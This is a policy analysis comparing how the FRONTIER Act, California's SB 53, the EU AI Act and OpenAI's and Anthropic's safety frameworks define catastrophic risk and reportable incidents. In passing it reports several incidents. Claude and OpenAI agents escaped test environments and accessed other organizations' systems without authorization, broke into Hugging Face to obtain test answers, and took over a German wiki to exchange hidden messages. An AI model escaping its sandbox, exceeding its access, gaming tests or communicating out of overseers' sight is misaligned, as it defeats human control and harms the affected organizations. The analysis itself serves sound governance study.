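The change to loss of control could also affect whether companies must report incidents like some that have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) states that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. California's rule on loss of control would not require a report if nobody was injured. The FRONTIER Act might, but it does not specify whether a model leaving its test environment counts as loss of control or only as a flaw in the test.

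The federal bill also defines "large" developers differently from California. It requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years, while California's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. A new company that had raised billions from investors but had relatively little revenue could be large under the federal bill but not in California.

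### Weighing benefits against risk

The FRONTIER Act attempts to specify how much catastrophic risk is too much, which SB 53 does not do. Its standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison must account for the probability and size of both.

The standard would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to report on the company at least every six months.

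If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill a million people, its expected death toll is 1,000. If the assessor expects the model to save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research, the benefits outweigh the risk and the mitigation is acceptable.

The standard compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so it allows more risk from more useful models. The idea is sensible, because a fixed limit on risk could block a model that would save far more people than it endangered. But the standard does not require a company to take every worthwhile precaution. If a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk in this example and save an expected 500 lives, the company could leave it out and still pass.

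The bill also leaves the hardest parts of the calculation to the assessors. It has no rule for comparing deaths with economic gains, or for deciding whether one disaster is worse than scattered deaths with the same expected total. Each assessor would propose its own methods when applying for a license, and the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would decide whether those methods were adequate. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

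If an assessor found the mitigation inadequate, it would recommend corrective action, but its finding alone would not stop a release. Assessors would have broad protection from lawsuits over harm that results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model they had assessed gave terrorists new help with a nerve agent. If 60 people died, the families could sue the assessor only for willful misconduct, but if 40 died and nobody else was seriously injured, the families could argue that the harm was too small to be catastrophic and that the protection did not apply.

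### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. None of the three state laws gives an official a similar power.

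The process has two stages:

- The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
- The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a written finding with the facts behind it. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

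A provisional order served on March 1 would therefore lapse by April 15. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing within 10 days, and the department would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The developer could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds, so it might lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

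Consequences this heavy require a clear definition of "imminent", which the bill lacks. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present long before any harm is near. If there is a material chance that a model will help with an attack in five years, the risk arguably exists today. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that poses a catastrophic risk, and "imminent" would add nothing. A court would probably try to give the word some meaning, but the bill specifies no period of time or probability to guide it.

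The definition would also limit the government. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. They would have to use this procedure if a model threatened to kill 3,000 people, but could use whatever other legal powers they had if it threatened to kill 30, because that risk would be too small to count as catastrophic.

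### A threshold that can only rise

The act uses thresholds for operations (10^26), revenue and spending to determine which models and companies it covers. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill calls for a review at least every two years, with the aim of covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others.

The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could eventually be as dangerous as a larger one is now. The sensible response would be to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. The bill does equip the Under Secretary to address the opposite problem, which is that cheaper hardware lets many more developers afford 10^26 operations,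 including some whose models are well behind the frontier.

As in the three states, only legislators could change the 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Preemption of state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill differs in this respect from the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe.

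States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, because they concern disclosures by employees, not developers. A state could argue that its other obligations are not "new" because they are already in force, although the sponsors clearly intend to override them.

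The sponsors' main argument is that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The argument is weak for the definition of catastrophic risk, because the three states already use the same one. It is stronger for reporting deadlines and audits, on which the states already differ. More states could also pass laws that differ from these.

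Opponents object both to preemption and to what Congress offers in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That argument applies to executive orders and agency rules but has little force against the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can override state law.

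The better objection to the FRONTIER Act is that states could not correct its mistakes. On paper, it is stricter than SB 53 in several respects, with audits, faster reports and emergency orders. But it would block state laws with no end date, whereas the June draft would have done so for only three years. If the compute threshold became outdated, the regulator could not lower it and states could not fill the gap in the three areas.

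One such gap would open immediately because the federal duty to report incidents covers only frontier models, while the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving any "AI model". If a model trained with 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, the developer would have no federal duty to report the escape, and states could not impose one.

A lower federal harm threshold would also leave states less room to regulate, because the bill would preempt state rules on transparency and audits only for catastrophic risks. A state could probably still require developers to publish their plans for preventing attacks that would kill 10 to 50 people, because such attacks fall below the federal threshold. For incident reporting, the bill refers instead to "catastrophic harm", which it does not define.

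### The White House accord

The federal government has also sought voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino reports that the two-page accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, a team inside each company to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The controls should address cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. Mascellino mentions no definition of catastrophic harm and no threshold in deaths or dollars.

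An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without having a definition of catastrophic harm, but to judge whether the controls are strong enough, the auditor needs to know which harms they are supposed to prevent. The companies could supply a definition in the standards for controls that they plan to set in January 2027. The auditors may start work before those standards exist, because the companies are due to hire them by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

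## How does the European Union define systemic risk and serious incidents?

The European Union's AI Act defines risks and events separately, with no counterpart to California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. "Systemic risk" covers only large-scale risks, and it determines which models bring extra duties and which dangers their developers must manage. "Serious incident" determines what developers must report, and one death can be enough. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to follow it.

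### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the field advances, so a model that qualified in 2024 might not qualify on its capabilities in 2026, even though it is just as dangerous.

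The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore normally counts as having systemic risk in the EU, but it can't count as posing a catastrophic risk under the three US state laws.

A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, perhaps because training went badly and the model performs far below the most advanced ones, but the Commission can reject the argument.

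The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of users, and it presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A small but capable model can therefore come under the EU rules, while California's definition excludes it automatically.

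The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure without a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) can block the change. The Commission could lower the threshold if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the US regulator raise its threshold but not lower it.

### Which risks are systemic

Three conditions make a risk systemic under the Act:

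- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples. It also lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, which would not count in California unless they led to enough casualties or property damage. (Insurers use "systemic risk" for something else, losses that strike many policies at once.)

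The first condition excludes dangers that weaker models also pose. If a much older model could have written the hospital attackers' software equally well, the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities. But a developer could not make this argument just because a rival's frontier model offers the same help, since that model has high-impact capabilities too.

### What makes an incident serious

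A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug and the patient dies, that is a serious incident. The definition doesn't require the harm to come about in a particular way or to be widespread.

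The required level of harm varies by item. Damage to property must be "serious", but the Act gives no amount in euros. An infringement of fundamental rights doesn't have to be serious, so on a literal reading a hiring system that illegally rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity would qualify. Disruption of infrastructure has to be serious and irreversible. A four-day hospital closure might not meet that test, though the 40 deaths in the hospital attack could still make it a serious incident.

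### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It doesn't specify how. Independent experts drafted a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with more detail, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

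- **CBRN:** a model makes attacks with these weapons significantly easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

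The first three overlap with California's pathways, but the cyber risk is broader because it includes help for human attackers. A signatory would therefore have to consider attacks like the one on the hospitals. Manipulation has no equivalent in California's definition. Signatories must also look for systemic risks not on the list, such as other threats to public health or fundamental rights.

### How companies set their own limits

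For each of the four risks, a signatory must define its own "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

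Suppose a company defines three tiers for biological weapons. In the lowest tier, its model can explain published laboratory methods. In the middle tier, it can help a biology student complete a difficult step, and in the highest, it can guide the student through the whole process. The company might accept the middle tier with good safeguards but not the highest. A rival might accept the highest tier with stronger safeguards. The Code allows both policies if the companies can justify them.

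If a risk is unacceptable, the company must act to reduce it, for example by delaying the release or restricting access. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, emphasizes that companies must set their criteria in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when they are about to release a model. This constraint is limited because companies can revise their tiers between releases if they explain why, and the original tiers might have been too lenient. OpenAI has already written tiers to comply with the Code.

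### Reporting deadlines

The Code also sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They depend on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the company learns of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a cyberattack | 5 |
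| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

A company must report a serious incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code allows five times as long to report a death as to report an infrastructure failure. This may be because officials can still limit an ongoing power failure, while it takes longer to establish how a model contributed to a death.

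If the developer learned on March 1 that its model had helped the hospital attackers, it would have to report the cyberattack by March 6, or by March 3 if the closures counted as irreversible. In California it would probably have no duty to report the attack, because criminals directed it.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so the Code's five-day deadline may cover some events that the definition does not. The Act also defines serious incidents only for AI systems, a problem the Code avoids by referring to the involvement of a model.

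### A definition without deaths or dollars

The EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty or dollar threshold and no single-incident rule, so it can cover harm spread among many victims. If 1,000 unconnected fraudsters stole a total of $2 billion, a single-incident rule would exclude the thefts, but in the EU they could count as a significant impact on the market. The definition can also cover harm that is hard to express in deaths or money, such as a campaign that deceives ten million voters.

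The disadvantage is that the threshold for "significant" is unclear. If a developer expects that its model could contribute to €300 million in losses across the EU, the Act does not specify whether that is enough. The developer must make that judgment and, under the Code, decide how much of the risk is acceptable. Two companies with equally dangerous models can reach different answers, which outsiders will find hard to compare.

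Adding numerical thresholds to the EU's definitions would remove only some of this uncertainty. California's law has such thresholds, but developers must still decide which risks are material. The EU has a stronger check on those decisions because the Commission can demand a company's reasoning, evaluate its model and require it to reduce the risk. California's law does not give any official comparable powers.

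The EU's broad definition seems right for deciding what companies should examine but too vague for deciding when they should stop. The Commission could improve it by publishing indicative figures for each of the four risks, such as the number of deaths that a company's highest tier should be designed to prevent. Companies would still have to assess harms that don't fit the figures.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

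In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a law meant to simplify its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the 10^25 presumption, the duties in Article 55, or the definitions of systemic risk and serious incident.

The omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding decision. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Developers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance. But under the omnibus, codes do not create a "presumption of conformity", which means that signing the Code does not prove that a company has obeyed the law.

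Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, have a separate duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on this duty. Under the omnibus, the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, so the duty will probably have little effect before then. After that, a company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it will normally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

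### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

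The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked other organizations. It considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules as of early December.

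Several incidents have shown that it is unclear what companies must report. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but Regnier would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The five-day deadline might apply if the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach.

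The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The Act may also fail to cover unreleased models. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test. The US state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report this, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

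Whether the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is reportable under the EU AI Act is disputed. OpenAI says that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) nevertheless considers the incident reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. The research and testing exemptions might not cover the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market.

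This gap is serious because a company's most capable model is often one it has not yet released, and engineers may test it with its safeguards turned off. Lowering the 10^25 threshold would not help, because the exemption covers any model that is not on the market, however much computation went into training it.

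## How do AI companies define catastrophic harm in their own policies?

To manage the worst dangers from their models, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary safety policy, in which the company can define catastrophic harm as it likes, and a compliance framework for meeting legal duties such as those in California's SB 53. The voluntary policies came first. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, such policies became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But lawmakers chose their own harm thresholds, and the voluntary policies mostly concern harms much larger than those thresholds.

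OpenAI's voluntary policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its compliance framework is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic's voluntary policy is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and its compliance framework is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's definition has changed a lot since the first version of its voluntary policy (Anthropic, 2023), so the table includes both the first and current versions.

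| Document | Term | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first voluntary policy (September 2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
| OpenAI's voluntary policy (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's compliance framework (May 2026) | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
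| Anthropic's current voluntary policy (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |

### Severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

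OpenAI's threshold is far above the one in California's SB 53, but its definition is broader in some ways. It counts economic damage in general, not only damage to property. If criminals used a model to write software that stopped bank payments for a week, and businesses lost $300 billion in sales, OpenAI's definition would cover the attack even if it hurt nobody and damaged no property. SB 53 probably would not count the lost sales.

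OpenAI's definition also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If attackers used a model in 100 separate attacks that killed 30 people each, the total of 3,000 deaths could qualify as severe harm. Under SB 53, each attack would fall below the threshold.

The definition helps OpenAI decide which capabilities to monitor most closely. It currently has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join the list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

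- OpenAI can identify a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- At least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm.
- Existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the same outcome at the same scale or cost, or for the same kind of attacker.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to remedy it.

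OpenAI drew partly on a framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for these criteria.

The hospital attack, with 65 casualties and $1.2 billion in losses, falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But OpenAI would still track the capability behind it, because a larger cyberattack could reach the threshold, and safeguards against the larger attack might well stop the smaller one too. The high threshold therefore excludes less than it seems to. It matters most for harms that could not plausibly reach it, such as burglaries in which a model helps choose the houses.

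OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable can exclude some very large losses. Suppose unreliable AI advice gradually makes a country's businesses less productive, at a cost of $400 billion over 20 years. The loss is large enough, but it happens slowly and the businesses could reverse the harm by changing how they use AI. OpenAI might study such a problem without making it a Tracked Category.

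OpenAI sets High and Critical capability thresholds for each Tracked Category. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach Critical in any category. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

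OpenAI's definition of severe harm may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because Astra was close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra two weeks later, but a newer edition may since have replaced the 2025 figures.

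### The legal definition in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Its definition includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss.

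OpenAI's wording closely follows California's SB 53 but leaves out serious injuries. All 65 casualties in the hospital attack would count under SB 53, but only the 40 deaths would count under OpenAI's definition. A chemical attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 200 would also fall below OpenAI's threshold, even though its 230 casualties are more than four times the number SB 53 requires.

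Leaving out serious injuries probably makes no legal difference. OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including", so they are examples rather than limits. It also adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk by reference at the start of the document, and a company can't reduce its duties under a law by paraphrasing it inaccurately. But employees may rely on the short version when they decide which scenarios to examine, and they could overlook an attack that injures many people but kills few. Adding "or serious injuries" would solve the problem.

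OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework use the term "severe harm" differently, which is confusing. The Frontier Governance Framework describes systemic risk as including risks of severe harm, and then gives the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 300 people would therefore be severe harm under the first document but not the second.

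OpenAI acknowledges that its compliance framework and its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. It says the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework also doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. For example, a specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations would normally fall outside the compliance framework, but OpenAI could still assess it under the Preparedness Framework.

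The documents also cover different dangers. The compliance framework includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, because the EU's Code requires it. The Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation, but it treats AI self-improvement as a separate danger, while the compliance framework puts self-improvement under loss of control.

The difference in harm thresholds seems to have little effect on how OpenAI tests its models for weapons and cyberattacks. The upper two tiers for these dangers in the compliance framework closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, in places word for word. For example, a model reaches the relevant level in both documents if it can give a novice more help creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. This test does not depend on whether the possible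 death toll is 51 or 5,000.

### Anthropic's definition from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic originally defined catastrophic risk as the risk of "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's later definition of severe harm uses the same orders of magnitude but also counts grave injuries.

Anthropic's definition covered only devastation that an AI model caused directly and that would not have been possible without it. The company excluded broader social processes in which AI might play only an indirect role. For example, a biological attack could count if a model had helped a novice make the weapon, but deaths in a civil war probably would not count if AI had slowly weakened trust in the government beforehand.

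Read literally, "directly caused by an AI model" might exclude the biological attack too, since the novice would release the weapon. But Anthropic listed misuse by people as one of its two main sources of catastrophic risk, so it can't have meant to exclude every case in which a person takes the final step. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" fits such cases better.

Anthropic measured the danger its models added by comparing them with sources such as search engines and textbooks. It ruled out comparisons with other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". SB 53 later ruled out the same comparisons in its exclusion for public information.

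Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. By version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had organized this commitment around capability thresholds. One was the ability to help people with basic technical training acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An evaluator could apply this threshold without deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe.

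### Anthropic's "plain meaning"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, introduced a different definition of "catastrophic risk", which version 3.4 retains. The term now generally means the risk of the worst harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning" instead of adopting a definition from any law. It addresses specific legal thresholds in separate compliance frameworks.

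Version 3.4 is still current. Anthropic (2026) lists it as the newest version on a page updated on December 2.

The plain meaning of "catastrophic" is less clear than Anthropic suggests. People often call a flood that kills 200 people catastrophic, but nobody would call it an existential threat, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Anthropic's examples therefore imply a much higher threshold than ordinary usage. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have matched the company's 2023 examples, but it is hard to say whether it would meet the current definition.

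How Anthropic defines "catastrophic" matters more now that the word appears in its capability thresholds. In 2025, the threshold for helping people with basic training covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 version covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could help a chemistry student make enough nerve agent to kill 500 people, but nothing worse, would probably have crossed the 2025 threshold. To apply the 2026 threshold, Anthropic would first have to decide whether 500 deaths are catastrophic.

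Anthropic gives one concrete comparison, in a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers weapons that could cause a disaster at least about as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The February version required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but Anthropic revised it in May to better match the threat it was concerned about.

The comparison doesn't apply to the rest of the policy. If it did, the threshold for people with basic training would cover only those known weapons that could kill millions, which would make little sense. Anthropic seems to use "catastrophic" for a wide range of harms, from large terrorist attacks to the end of civilization, and doesn't define the lower end of that range.

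A vague definition has some advantages. Nobody can predict the death toll of an attack precisely enough to distinguish 900 deaths from 1,100, and a fixed number might tempt a company to ignore dangers just below it. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains which dangers it has assessed and why. Readers can judge the reasoning in those reports without a numerical threshold, but they can't check whether the company has applied the same standard each time.

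The vagueness could also affect whether Anthropic delays a model. Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead in highly capable AI and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Suppose it has such a lead, and its new model might help terrorists kill 2,000 people but poses no threat to global stability. If "catastrophic" covers such an attack, Anthropic would have to delay the model until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained. If the term covers only global disasters, the policy would not require a delay, although the company could still choose one.

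### Anthropic's compliance framework and policy proposal

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as the company's view of best practice, even where that differs from the law.

The compliance framework covers some subjects more fully than the voluntary policy does. Version 3.4 of the voluntary policy has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (systems with aims that their developers did not intend) and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons. A model that made cyberattacks much easier would still be a clear concern under the compliance framework.

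When it advises lawmakers, Anthropic (2026) instead supports the definition in California's SB 53. The main text of its Advanced AI Framework refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" without giving numbers, and a footnote directs readers to SB 53. Legislators who copied the main text without the footnote would pass a law with no numerical threshold for harm.

The proposal may be consistent with the voluntary policy. A law needs a definition that regulators and courts can apply to companies that may disagree with it, while a company writing rules for itself can rely more on its own judgment. However, the company now uses "catastrophic risk" for events that kill 51 people when it addresses legislators, and for threats to civilization when it describes its own commitments.

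### Other developers

Most other large developers gave no figures when they described the worst harms in their 2025 voluntary frameworks. Meta's framework covered catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm. Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm", Amazon to significant harm to the public, and Microsoft to large-scale risks to national security and public safety.

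The exception was xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. Its 2025 framework gave figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These figures are close to those in the first RAISE text and far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Companies revise their frameworks often, so these 2025 definitions may be out of date.

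Some frameworks don't focus on catastrophes. METR notes that those of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains. A company that sells AI to banks, for instance, may worry more about a model that leaks customer records than about one that helps to make a weapon.

These differences matter less for companies that qualify as large frontier developers under SB 53. Such companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk as California defines it, but the law does not require them to use that definition in their voluntary policies or elsewhere.

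### Why companies use two definitions

A good argument for a higher threshold in a voluntary policy is that a company has a limited number of experts, and an attack that could kill a million people deserves more of their time than one that could kill 60. If both are in one category, the company might spend most of its effort on the smaller attack because it is more likely and easier to study. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for its high threshold, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most.

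Separate documents also let a company respond to dangers that legislators have not addressed. Both companies' voluntary policies have thresholds for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could lead to models that evade control. SB 53 has no pathway for this speedup, so a company that waited for the law to cover it might act too late.

On a less favorable interpretation, having two definitions lets a company call a risk catastrophic in one context and not in another. Suppose tests show that a model has a material chance of helping terrorists kill 200 people, but almost no chance of causing a global disaster. Anthropic could truthfully state that the model's catastrophic risk is low, as its voluntary policy defines the term, even though the model could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Most people who read the statement in a news story would not know which definition applied.

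SB 53 offers some protection because it prohibits developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The company could respond that it had published its own definition and followed it. A court would then have to decide whether a definition in a footnote keeps a statement from being misleading. The answer might depend on where the company made the statement, because readers of a product announcement could not find the footnote as easily as readers of the policy.

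OpenAI states that its definitions may differ from California's legal definition, and Anthropic explains that its own is not the legal one. Readers can compare OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties with California's 50 deaths, but Anthropic gives no lower limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how far its definition is from the state's.

A higher harm threshold doesn't guarantee a stronger commitment, so the argument that voluntary policies aim at worse dangers is also only partly convincing. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused might fall behind less careful ones. That is a serious argument, but as a result, the policy with the more alarming definition now contains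 fewer unconditional promises than it did in 2023. More generally, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

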